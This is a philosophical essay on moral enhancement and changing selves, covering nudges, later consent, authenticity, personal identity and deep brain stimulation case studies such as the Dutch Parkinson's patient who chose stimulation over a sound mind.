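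The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, so the reasoning supports both choices. Harman thinks this does not fully explain the mistake, because someone might conclude that both choices are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is better either, because a woman who is barely coping with four children might be far more glad to have had a fifth than to have stopped at four, even if the fifth made the whole family worse off.

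Another of Harman's examples is closer to moral enhancement. Someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves. She knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would come to value those traits. Harman argues that treating this as a reason to join depends on the same faulty step, though many people would think it a fair reason. The recruit would later be glad she joined partly because of her new values, so her gladness would not show that they were better than her old ones.

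Harman still thinks expected gladness is usually a good sign. She will be glad she worked on the paper, for example, because working on it really is the better choice. Gladness becomes a poor guide when it comes from misleading evidence, from attachment to a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last could easily be true of the changed judge, who finds his old rulings heartless.

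The same problem affects advice from people who have already changed. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) argues that a woman can rationally rely on what mothers tell her about the value of motherhood, but considers the objection that mothers may be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

### Judging a nudge afterwards

Governments sometimes influence people's choices without removing any options, for instance by listing the healthy food first on a cafeteria menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised these "nudges", say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that if the person had all the relevant evidence, time to reflect and no biases, he would say afterwards that the nudge had made him better off. Officials have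 to work out what he would say, but can do so without asking him.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, thinks the test in his title is easy to apply in many cases. A man with heart disease wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. A harder case is a woman who prefers whichever health plan is the default, cheap or expensive. Officials can't use her approval to choose the default, because she would approve of either. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. He concludes that in such cases officials must consider more directly which option is better for people. The test still rules out defaults that people would dislike.

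*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) raises the same objection about life-changing decisions. People might be happy whichever way they chose, so their later approval does not pick out one answer. Measures of welfare might settle the matter, but it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

Pettigrew shows that the test can also give an answer that seems wrong. In his Happy Parent case, a man prefers to remain childless but knows that he would love an adopted child. The numbers show how much he would value each life at different times:

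| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After deciding not to adopt | 12 | 8 |

If the government nudged the man into adopting a child, he would be delighted afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test. Giving him more evidence and removing his biases would not change this, since loving his child is not a bias. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Open for Debate blog, Pettigrew points out that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might pass if the man valued the result enough.

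### Asking before and after

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. The nudge would not meet this requirement, because the Happy Parent would object beforehand. A secret dose of the compassion pill would not meet it either, because the judge now objects to it.

Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent case, which draws on Bykvist, shows why this is not enough:

| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
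|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

This man slightly prefers parenthood now and would still prefer it after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption fits his preferences both before and after. But he would value his life at only 12 if he adopted and at 120 if he stayed childless, which seems much better, even though he would always slightly wish he had adopted. His preference between the two lives doesn't show that adopting would make both seem worse to him.

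Pettigrew's replacement test also requires approval at both times, but it uses the weighted average of the man's present, past and future values instead of only the values he has when asked. Suppose he always gives three-quarters of the weight to his self at the time and a quarter to the other self. Before adopting, the Happy Parent scores parenthood at ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The other scores follow in the same way:

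| | Adopting, judged before | Adopting, judged after | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 38 | 98 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 99 | 41 | 120 |

The nudge now fails for the Unhappy Parent, as it should, but passes for the Happy Parent. Pettigrew accepts this second result, even though he introduced the Happy Parent as a case where approving the nudge seemed wrong.

Changing the weights does not easily avoid that result. If w is the weight that the Happy Parent gives his present self, adopting scores 8w + 128(1 − w) = 128 − 120w before the decision, which is more than 12 unless w is above about 0.97. A pill that made people delighted enough with their new values could also pass the test, so the test is risky to use for moral enhancement.

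Pettigrew requires that the weights be the person's own, and he lets the person give zero weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. If the person hasn't chosen any weights, officials need strong evidence of what weights the person would choose. Without it, Pettigrew says, officials would be abusing their power by shaping citizens' aims, much as they would by requiring party propaganda in schools. He doesn't think autonomy explains why this is wrong. On a common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them, and the happy parent could do that.

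These tests concern what officials may do without asking. A doctor can ask the judge, and if he refuses the pill, she may not treat him just because a calculation shows that he would later be delighted.

### Can consent come late?

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that people can sometimes consent to something after it has happened. He distinguishes such consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the damage. On Chwang's view, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and people can do that afterwards as well as beforehand.

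Chwang's view works well for an example from Mill. You see a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, have no time to warn him, and pull him back. You can reasonably expect that he won't mind once you explain. Critics object that the man might die before he can say so. Chwang replies that a surgeon can also be wrong about whether a patient consented beforehand, for example because someone has tampered with the evidence.

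Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, rejects consent after the fact. In one of her examples, a patient with a broken nose agrees to have it repaired but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun says the surgeon still seriously wronged him. She seems right, because the patient had refused, whereas the man on the bridge had not, and there was no time to ask him. The patient can forgive the surgeon, but that doesn't mean the surgeon had permission when he operated.

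Even Chwang rejects consent produced by brainwashing, whether it comes before or after the act, because it bypasses the person's own reasoning. If someone secretly gave the judge a pill that made him stop minding that he had taken it, his later consent would be worthless for that reason.

A person can also approve of a change before and after it but refuse it in between. Sun describes a woman who was about to swing off a cliff on a rope. The woman had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump, but at the edge she repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her, and afterwards she was glad. The philosopher Tom Dougherty thinks that earlier consent can sometimes outweigh a refusal that comes from fear or pain. Sun replies that fear and pain are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent, and that people often underestimate them when they are calm, so she thinks the boyfriend wronged the woman.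 Similarly, if the judge asked to stop his treatment in the third month, the doctor couldn't justify continuing it on the grounds that the judge had agreed in January and would probably be grateful by December.

### Gratitude without consent, and regret after it

Consent and later approval can come apart in either direction:

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Consented beforehand** | The judge takes a pill for his racial aversion and is glad that his rulings are fairer. | A man takes an empathy drug to become a better father, then finds the suffering of strangers unbearable and wishes he had refused. |
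| **Did not consent** | A clerk secretly gives the pill to the judge's colleague, who thought his own aversion justified. He later learns what she did and thanks her. | A man discovers that a secret government programme has made him more docile, and he is furious. |

The colleague's gratitude doesn't show that the clerk was entitled to drug him. If anything justified drugging him, it was the protection of defendants, and that justification would be just as good if he hated her for it. His forgiveness is also hard to interpret, because he might never have forgiven her without the pill.

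The father's regret likewise doesn't make his earlier consent invalid. If he understood the risks and chose freely, the doctor did not wrong him. But if the doctor knew that many patients had this reaction and didn't tell him, his consent was defective when he gave it, and would have been even if he had ended up happy.

Regret doesn't prove that the change was morally bad either. A man who acquires a conscience may wish he hadn't, because he now feels guilty about how he treated his family, even though they may be much better off.

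### When later approval counts for more

Later approval is better evidence when people approve only of good results. Researchers could give a pill to many judges and compare how glad they were with how fair their sentences had become. If the judges who became less fair were just as pleased as the others, their approval would be weak evidence of fairness. Researchers should ask the judges how well their lives were going as well as whether they would take the pill again, since the Unhappy Parent would answer the two questions very differently.

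Approval also counts for more if the person judges by standards that the intervention did not change. The judge who loses his racial aversion can still assess the result by his standard of impartial justice, but the compassion pill would alter that standard. Before taking the pill, he could write down what would count as failure, such as giving very different sentences for similar crimes, and leave the note with a colleague. A year later he might find the note heartless, but he would still know whether his earlier self would have called the result a failure.

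The best evidence would be approval that lasted after the change was reversed. If the judge stopped taking the pill, got his old values back and still thought the year on it had been an improvement, the pill's current effects could not explain his approval. He would also remember both outlooks, though he might remember the compassionate one too fondly. If he approved only while taking the pill, his approval would count for much less. Doctors can make a similar comparison in patients whose brain stimulators can be switched off, but nobody can make it after a permanent change.

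## Authenticity, and whether the same person remains

If the compassion pill is permanent, the judge can never return to his old outlook and compare the two. Someone who distrusts his approval of the change might object that his new compassion isn't really his own, because it came from a pill, or that the contented man on the bench isn't the judge who signed the consent form. People often conflate these objections, but it is hard to hold both. The first assumes that the same man now has values that don't belong to him. If the man on the bench is someone else, as the second assumes, the compassion might belong to him as fully as anyone's temperament does.

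Specker and colleagues report that Douglas similarly distinguished two senses of losing one's identity in his 2008 article: becoming a completely different person (the strong sense) and changing some of one's most fundamental characteristics (the weak sense). He added that people have reason to preserve those characteristics only if they are good.

### Finding a self or making one

The first objection is about authenticity, and whether it succeeds depends on what a self is. *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’?* contrasts the view that people discover an existing self and try to live by it with the view that they create themselves within the limits that genes and society set. On the first view, an offender who chooses a drug to help him feel remorse might betray the self he discovered, but on the second he is making a better one.

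The bioethicist Carl Elliott defends a version of the first view, on which the self is partly given to us and not just a product of our choices. A simple version of this view would count against the judge's choice to remove his racial aversion, because he has had it since childhood.

DeGrazia defends the second view. He holds that authenticity requires honesty and autonomy, and that a person acts autonomously under three conditions:

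1. She acts as she does because she prefers to.
2. She has that preference because she identifies with it and wants to have it.
3. Her identifying with it doesn't come mainly from influences that she would find alienating if she thought carefully about them.

The judge can meet all three when he takes the pill for his aversion. He wants to take it, he is glad to be someone who wants this, and the wish comes from his own sense of justice.

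In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, Erler (2010) doubts that people can disown a trait just by rejecting it. He imagines Oscar, a gay man who is ashamed of his orientation. Ten years of therapy fail to change it, but then a drug does. On DeGrazia's view, being gay was never part of Oscar's true self, because he never identified with it. Erler finds this implausible, since Oscar's orientation made a large difference to his life whether he liked it or not.

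By the same reasoning, the aversion is part of the judge. Douglas, by contrast, says that such emotions belong at most to a "brute" self, so weakening them frees the true self. Erler's view seems better here. A defendant who got two extra years because of the aversion could fairly blame the judge, and the judge could not excuse himself by saying that only his brute self had passed sentence.

Yet Erler doesn't conclude that the judge should keep the aversion. He treats authenticity as the virtue of staying true to yourself when doing so is valuable, and staying true to a prejudice has no value. His harder case is Elisabeth, whose classmates bullied her. She still resents them and envies her friend Sonya, who went through much the same and bears no grudge. Elisabeth dulls the emotional force of her memories, forgives the bullies and is happier. Erler thinks her choice is inauthentic because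 she had good reason for her resentment and interfered with her own disposition to feel it.

That verdict is debatable, since people usually admire someone who lets go of a grudge after years of effort. But the example shows a loss that a doctor should mention. If a pill dulled the judge's anger at cruelty, he would stop responding to something that deserves anger.

Many recent accounts combine the two views. *Memory Modification and Authenticity* gives the example of a shy man who can't simply decide not to be shy. To be authentic, he has to admit that he is shy, even while he tries to change. Technologies that make the self easier to alter would leave people with less to discover about themselves and more to decide. Once an effective pill for his aversion exists, a judge who knows he has the aversion and does nothing is choosing to keep it.

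### Owning a desire by endorsing it

In Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is a person's own only if he identifies with it wholeheartedly, meaning that he wants to have it, without ambivalence. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly looks for harmony between a person's desires and his second-order preferences about them.

These accounts explain why some side effects feel alien. In another of Erler's cases, a confident journalist takes a drug to improve his memory and finds that he can't forget even his smallest failures. He hates his new feelings of worthlessness, so on Frankfurt's view they aren't his own, and on Erler's account his life has become less authentic. If propranolol made the judge listless and he minded, we could say the same about him on any of these accounts.

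The accounts disagree more about the two pills:

| | Pill for the racial aversion | Compassion pill |
|---|---|---|
| The self is found (Erler) | It changes his true self, but the part it removes is not worth keeping | It is inauthentic if his commitment to treating like cases alike was worth keeping |
| The self is made (DeGrazia) | It is authentic if he chooses it honestly and autonomously | The new compassion is his own unless he would find its source alienating |
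| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | It removes a feeling he never owned | The new compassion is his own as soon as he endorses it |

The compassion pill poses a problem for endorsement accounts, as it does for any appeal to second-order preferences, because it changes the judge's endorsement along with his desire. A year later he passes Frankfurt's test, but he would also pass if the pill had made him wholeheartedly cruel. DeGrazia's third condition is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that the person would not find the influence alienating. The judge would find it alienating now, but after the change, reflecting just as carefully, he might be deeply grateful for it.

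If autonomy requires you to endorse your preferences, it matters when you have to endorse them. Pettigrew calls this the problem of the fractured self. If you only have to endorse your preferences while you have them, an addict may count as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If you have to endorse them before you have them, then a man who did not want children and now loves his adopted daughter is not autonomous when he looks after her.

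Varelius (2019), in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, quotes Karsten Witt's objection that a patient's approval of a treatment is not his own if the treatment produced it and he had no control over it. Varelius disagrees. He describes Kelly, who uses a brain technology to become more creative, quicker and more cheerful. Her personality also changes in ways she didn't expect, and she approves because the technology has changed her. Her husband Larry wants the same improvements and gets them by eating well, exercising and sleeping eight hours a night. His personality also changes unexpectedly, and he is just as pleased. Hardly anyone would say that Larry's approval isn't his own, although the change in his brain bypasses his reasoning as much as Kelly's does. His change is slower and takes more effort, but Varelius argues that it is just as direct.

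The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a physical cause is enough to disqualify approval. It helps less with the compassion pill, because nothing suggests that Larry now admires what he used to think corrupt. If months of jogging had made him approve of taking bribes, people would be much less sure that his approval settled anything. Varelius also accepts that Kelly's original decision was not autonomous if she didn't know that her personality might change. In that case, her consent was defective even if her present approval is her own.

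### What people say about a changed person

The second complaint, that somebody else has taken the judge's place, seems to have some support from psychology. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online experiments with American participants to find out which parts of the mind people consider most important to identity.

In the first experiment, an accountant called Jim has a car accident in 2049, and surgeons replace part of his brain. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if he was mentally unchanged and 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 if he lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience.

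The second experiment is closer to the judge's situation. Participants imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). The other experiments involved a soul moving to a new body, reincarnation, and meeting a friend after forty years. Moral traits came first every time:

| Story | Participants | Moral traits | Next-highest category |
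|---|---|---|---|
| Brain transplant (1 to 7) | 148 | 4.8 | Memories and desires, 3.7 |
| Pill that removes a trait (0 to 100%) | 209 | 61% | Personality, 52% |
| Soul in a new body (1 to 7) | 318 | 4.7 | Memories, 4.2 |
| Reincarnation (how often people chose the trait as the one to survive) | 118 | 73% | Personality, 27% |
| Old friend who has changed (0 to 100%) | 79 | 62% | Personality, 45% |

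In the last experiment, people thought becoming racist would change the friend most, at 74%. The judge hopes to change in the opposite direction, and direction seems to matter. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more likely to say a man was still the same person if he had become kinder than if he had become crueller.

Later work helps to explain this by showing that people usually think everyone has a "true self" and that it is good. George Newman, Joshua Knobe and Paul Bloom found that when someone turns into a loving father, people say his true self has emerged, but when he turns into a neglectful one, they blame something more superficial. People judge what is good by their own values, and liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that a man's attraction to other men belonged to his true self.

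This makes appeals to the true self poor evidence in arguments about moral enhancement. People will tend to say that the compassion pill brought out the real judge if they approve of it and buried him if they disapprove, so they may only be repeating their opinion of the pill.

### Can moral enhancement kill?

Crutchfield, in *Moral Enhancement Can Kill*, draws a startling conclusion from the five experiments. He is the same philosopher who defended covert programmes, but here he warns that enhancement might end the lives of the people who undergo it. He imagines someone with a hundred moral traits who takes a drug and instantly has a hundred different ones:

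1. Moral traits are essential to a person's identity.
2. The drug has replaced all of hers at once.
3. The person who exists afterwards is therefore somebody else.
4. The original person no longer exists, and nobody can be alive without existing.
5. So the drug has killed her.

Crutchfield would call it murder if someone gave her the drug against her will, without justification and knowing what it would do. One objection is that only bodies live and die, and her body is fine. He replies that this would mean no person was ever alive, and that she has in any case lost everything that makes death bad.

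A person who volunteers for moral bioenhancement may survive it as the same person. Someone who asks for the drug presumably wants to be a better person, and if that wish outlasts the treatment, at least one of her moral traits remains. If the wish disappears too, Crutchfield says that taking the drug is plausibly suicide. It is odd for her survival to depend on one wish. Her consent also doesn't affect whether she survives, because someone with the same wish who took the drug unknowingly would survive for the same reason.

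The first step is the weakest. The experiments show that people rank moral traits above other traits, but a trait can rank first without being essential. When Jim lost his conscience entirely, the average answer was 4.8 on a scale where 4 was neutral, which is not a clear judgment that he had died. Strohminger and Nichols also say that they are describing what people think about identity, not what identity is.

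Crutchfield anticipates the objection that ordinary people might be wrong about identity. He answers that nobody is likely to find a way of observing identity directly, so asking people is a good start, and anyone who rejects their view needs an independent reason. But it isn't clear that people hold this view. If you say that a friend is not the same person after a year abroad, you don't mean that she has died and someone else has taken her place.

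Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *ONE—BUT NOT THE SAME*, tested which meaning people had in mind. They gave 183 people a version of the story about Jim and, as before, people agreed less that he was "still Jim" when he had no conscience than when he was unchanged. But they also asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors. Excluding the 12 participants who answered three or more, 93% said one when Jim had no conscience, compared with 86% when he was unchanged. Participants also agreed overwhelmingly that the patient had been born in Chicago, where the story said Jim grew up. In a second story, about a man whose brain injury changed him from cruel to kind or from kind to cruel, more than nine in ten counted one person.

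Some participants may have counted bodies rather than persons. The results still remove most of the support for the first step, because people who say "he isn't Jim any more" also say that only one man was ever involved.

### One man, one story, or a matter of degree

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the same person", numerical and narrative identity. Numerical identity concerns whether this is the same individual at two times. Narrative identity concerns which traits, actions and experiences make someone the person they are. *Enhancement and Identity* points out that the distinction is clear in philosophy, but people blur it in practice by mixing philosophical ideas with everyday ones.

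On most accounts of numerical identity, the judge is still the same person after taking the compassion pill. He has the same body and brain, which is enough for some philosophers. Others require psychological continuity, but he still remembers his childhood, recognises his wife and knows the law. Even Crutchfield allows that the person who wakes up after the drug may share her predecessor's memories.

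Few people could accept the consequences of the view that a person ceases to exist when a drug replaces all his moral traits. Suppose a state gave such a drug to a murderer. On this view, the prison would then be holding an innocent man, and the murderer's wife would be a widow who was free to remarry.

Narrative identity can change a great deal without anyone dying. Crutchfield mentions Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until a vision turned him into Paul the Apostle within days. But Paul could repent of the persecution only because he was the one who had done it. The judge could also tell a single story about his life in which he used to be strict, took a pill and became merciful. A drug might still damage that story if he couldn't make sense of the change. Some patients treated with brain stimulation say they no longer feel like themselves, and that deserves attention whether or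 not they are still the same people.

Gradual change is a difficult case for Crutchfield's view. If doctors replaced a woman's hundred moral traits one at a time, no single replacement would seem to kill her, yet none of the original traits would be left at the end. He suggests that there may be an exact threshold nobody can know, or that the answer depends on who is asking. Her colleagues at a charity, who knew her for her compassion, might be right to say she was gone, and her family, who noticed what had stayed the same, might also be right to say she was still there.

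Parfit's approach needs no exact threshold, because he thinks that what matters in survival can come in degrees. On his view, the changed judge is still largely the old one, but his earlier decisions might have somewhat less authority over him than if he had stayed the same. In Parfit's story of the young Russian socialist, the change instead limits the later self's authority, since the older man can't release his wife from the promise she made to the younger one.

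Doubts about identity don't affect consent to the first dose, because the man who takes it is the man who agreed to it. They matter more for later doses, and for any instructions he gave beforehand about how to treat the man he would become. If Crutchfield were right, the doctor would also have to list death among the risks, though he admits that nobody knows how a doctor could tell whether the patient had died.

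### Whose autonomy a doctor should protect

Even if the judge remains one man, his changing preferences make it unclear what respecting his autonomy involves. Pettigrew asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of the successive selves that make up that person. Saying that a self is autonomous at a time and a person over a lifetime doesn't settle the matter, because a self may last for years, and someone still has to decide which kind of autonomy takes priority when they conflict.

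When people bind themselves, what they want now conflicts with what they will want later. In Pettigrew's example, a tempted social media user could install an app that logs him off after five minutes, however much he then wants to stay. Many philosophers think that removing an option someone would have chosen reduces his autonomy. If each self has its own autonomy, the app reduces the online self's autonomy, but if autonomy belongs to the whole person, the app may help him live as he largely wants to. Pettigrew describes this problem but doesn't offer a solution.

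Suppose that in January the judge agrees to try a compassion pill that wears off after a month, and tells his doctor to end the trial if he starts giving very different sentences for similar crimes. By February he is doing this, but he is delighted with the pill and wants to continue. Medical practice treats him as the same person when it counts the January consent as his, but it lets him refuse treatment based on the values he has in February. The doctor therefore can't force an antidote on him. She can decline to prescribe more pills, because a patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to demand it. The judge can then decide about a second trial when his old values have returned. If the pill had been permanent, his instruction would have been useless unless she was willing to treat him against his will.

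## Deep brain stimulation and the choice between two states of oneself

The judge's one-month trial of the compassion pill has a real medical counterpart in deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which a stimulator under the skin of the chest sends current to electrodes in the patient's brain. Doctors can turn the current off, ask the patient what he wants, then turn it back on and ask him again.

Doctors use deep brain stimulation (DBS) mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, when drugs no longer control the symptoms well enough. Nobody knows exactly how it works. One hypothesis is that the current quietens the neurons around the electrode, much as destroying them would, but only while the current is on.

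Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that doctors should make use of the fact that DBS can be switched off. Most of its mental effects fade within a few hours, whereas surgery that destroys brain tissue is permanent and some psychiatric drugs take weeks to leave the body. The patient doesn't quite return to his old condition, because the electrodes leave scars, the brain may adapt to the current, and he remembers what he did while it was on. Over time, effects that were reversible at first may become permanent, so Meier and D'Sa want doctors to warn patients that they could lose the option of going back.

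Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that a DBS patient tends to judge the treatment while under its influence, because the current is usually on all the time and he must act to stop it. Someone on a daily drug, by contrast, decides each day whether to take it, often when the last dose has worn off.

### The Dutch patient

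Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the best-known case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A 62-year-old man had received electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain region involved in movement, to treat advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later he entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent.

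When they adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgment came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both a sound mind and a usable body. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between the two had narrowed as his disease progressed. He had two options:

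- He could live in a nursing home without effective stimulation, mentally well but severely disabled.
- He could live on a long-stay psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move acceptably and manage everyday activities.

The doctors asked the patient to choose while he was unstimulated, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose to receive stimulation and be hospitalized, and he entered a regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment, in line with his wishes.

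To ask him while he was unstimulated, the doctors needed to know only that he had capacity in that state and lacked it when manic. They didn't have to believe that his unstimulated values were better or more truly his own. He also knew both conditions from experience, so he was much better informed than Paul's would-be vampire. But he had been manic while free, and he may not have known what years of mania on a locked ward would be like.

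The philosopher Walter Glannon finds the choice paradoxical because the man used his autonomy to accept a treatment that would destroy it, leaving him unable to decide whether to continue. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when he was not. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said. A simpler possibility is that he cared more about being able to move than about thinking clearly. Whichever explanation was right, his doctors needed to make sure he understood that, once manic, he might never be in a position to change his mind.

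Doctors should look hard for a middle course before offering anyone this choice. Claeys, Van Roost and Lemmens report that when a Parkinson's patient in Ghent became manic after DBS, doctors restarted the stimulation gradually. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes another case, in which a 64-year-old man attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the current, but a moderate dose of an antipsychotic controlled it.

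### How often stimulation changes people

Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed Parkinson's patients for a widely quoted 2006 article. One said "I feel like a robot" and another "I feel like an electric doll". These remarks are good evidence that some patients feel estranged from themselves after DBS, but they don't show how many do or whether the current is responsible.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. Doctors implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

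Mr B. had never been a great music lover, though he had liked the Rolling Stones for decades. About six months after the operation he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. For years afterwards he listened to almost nothing else. When his stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

A taste in music is not a moral value, and nobody ran a blinded test on Mr B. But the repeated reversals make coincidence unlikely. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the current may have changed his taste indirectly, through his new confidence, since he felt like the hero of a film when he listened to Cash.

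In *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), Sanneke de Haan and colleagues discuss other OCD patients who have had to decide for themselves which changes to accept as their own. Some participants who used to avoid birthday parties, or sit quietly in a corner, now did most of the talking. DBS might have made them talkative or removed the compulsions that had kept them quiet. According to Pugh and colleagues, some patients in the study felt more like themselves, others found particular new behaviours alien, and one reported a more general change. The patients didn't think the treatment had changed their values, though de Haan and colleagues warn that patients' assessments of their own changes may be unreliable.

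Whether a change of personality is welcome also depends on what the treatment is for. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that such a change, usually an unwanted side effect in movement disorders, may be part of recovery from OCD. For example, a woman who stops checking the locks forty times a night has changed in the way she asked to.

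In 2018 Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that claims in the ethics literature went beyond the evidence. According to Pugh and colleagues' account of the paper, only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence linking DBS to changes in personality, identity and related traits. Eight studies had investigated such changes, and none had a control group. The patients might have changed because they were less ill, or because the disease no longer hid psychiatric symptoms they already had. Gilbert and colleagues also worried that speculation about lost selves could deter people from a treatment that would help them.

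An article by Pugh and colleagues about treating anorexia with DBS was among those criticised. They agree that these changes seem to be rare and that philosophers have given them disproportionate attention. But they had no direct data when they wrote the article, so they reasoned from how the treatment might work. They argued that stimulation would raise few worries about authenticity if it gave a patient more control over her compulsions, but more if it altered her emotions.

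They also doubt that better trials could always establish the cause. Suppose patients change when the current is on and change back when it is off, and their symptoms improve and worsen at the same times. The current may be changing them directly, or they may be different because they feel well. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group that had improved just as much without DBS. Such people are hard to find because doctors often use DBS only after other treatments have failed.

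Pugh and colleagues conclude that what causes a patient to change matters less than the change itself. That is probably true for a wife whose husband seems like a different person, but the cause can matter for treatment. If the current is spreading into a neighbouring part of the brain, newer electrodes may let doctors steer it away, but no adjustment to the stimulation will help if he has changed simply because he is no longer ill.

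Gilbert and colleagues' complaint about missing data also doesn't show that changes are rare. Two years before their article, Cyron (2016) wrote in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* that researchers had been hesitant to explore psychiatric effects, and that the results were ambiguous, though large studies at experienced centres tended to find less severe effects.

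Some later studies have comparison groups. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) asked 32 Parkinson's patients and their close relatives to look back and rate how the patient's personality had changed. Seventeen patients had DBS and fifteen had a pump that delivers medicine continuously.

| Change reported after DBS | Patients (of 17) | Relatives (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Less extraverted | 12 | 13 |
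| More neurotic (prone to worry and low mood) | 11 | 14 |

These proportions are large, but 11 of the 17 DBS patients also said they had become less conscientious, as did 10 of the 15 patients with pumps, who received no brain stimulation. The worsening disease could explain much of this, and patients may misremember what they were like years ago.

The randomised trial EARLYSTIM, which compared DBS plus drugs with drugs alone in people with early movement complications, had more favourable results. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports that stimulation reduced patients' mental ups and downs and the behavioural side effects of their medication. Everyone knew who was receiving DBS, which may have influenced the results, but the random allocation makes this better evidence than interviews or memories.

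Serious problems do occur. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists depression, mania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality as the most common, and describes them as poorly understood. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family caregivers described new irritability, impulsiveness or selfishness. Some of these changes disappeared within months and others lasted. A doctor can therefore honestly tell a patient that a drastic change is unlikely, but she can't give him a reliable figure for how likely smaller changes are.

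### Whose answer should count

The Dutch patient was competent in only one of his two states, but a harder problem arises when someone is competent in both and gives different answers. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has DBS for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. She can have a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a riskier one that might remove it. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers the simple operation. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers the riskier one. She understands the options equally well in both states.

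Several rules could decide whose answer counts:

| Rule | The Dutch patient | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the unstimulated answer | Stimulation and the psychiatric ward | The riskier operation |
| Follow the answer given with capacity | Stimulation and the psychiatric ward | No result, since she has capacity in both states |
| Require both answers to agree | Stimulation only if he also agrees when manic | No result until she agrees with herself |
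| Follow an advance directive | Whatever he decided while competent | Her directive, unless a later competent decision overrides it |

The first rule removes an outside influence, but the unstimulated state isn't neutral, because illness affects people's decisions too. Meier and D'Sa give the example of Margaret, whose epileptic seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information unless her stimulator is on, so asking her with it off would be absurd. They also think a device can become part of a patient's identity over the years, so the preferences she expresses with it on may be the authentic ones.

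Capacity is a better place to start, because it gives the right result for both Margaret and the Dutch patient. If a DBS patient seems unable to decide, Meier and D'Sa recommend changing the state of the stimulator at least once and trying again. English law already requires doctors to take all practicable steps to help people make their own decisions. Meier and D'Sa are more cautious about DBS for psychiatric disorders, because switching it off could cause extreme distress or make a patient dangerous.

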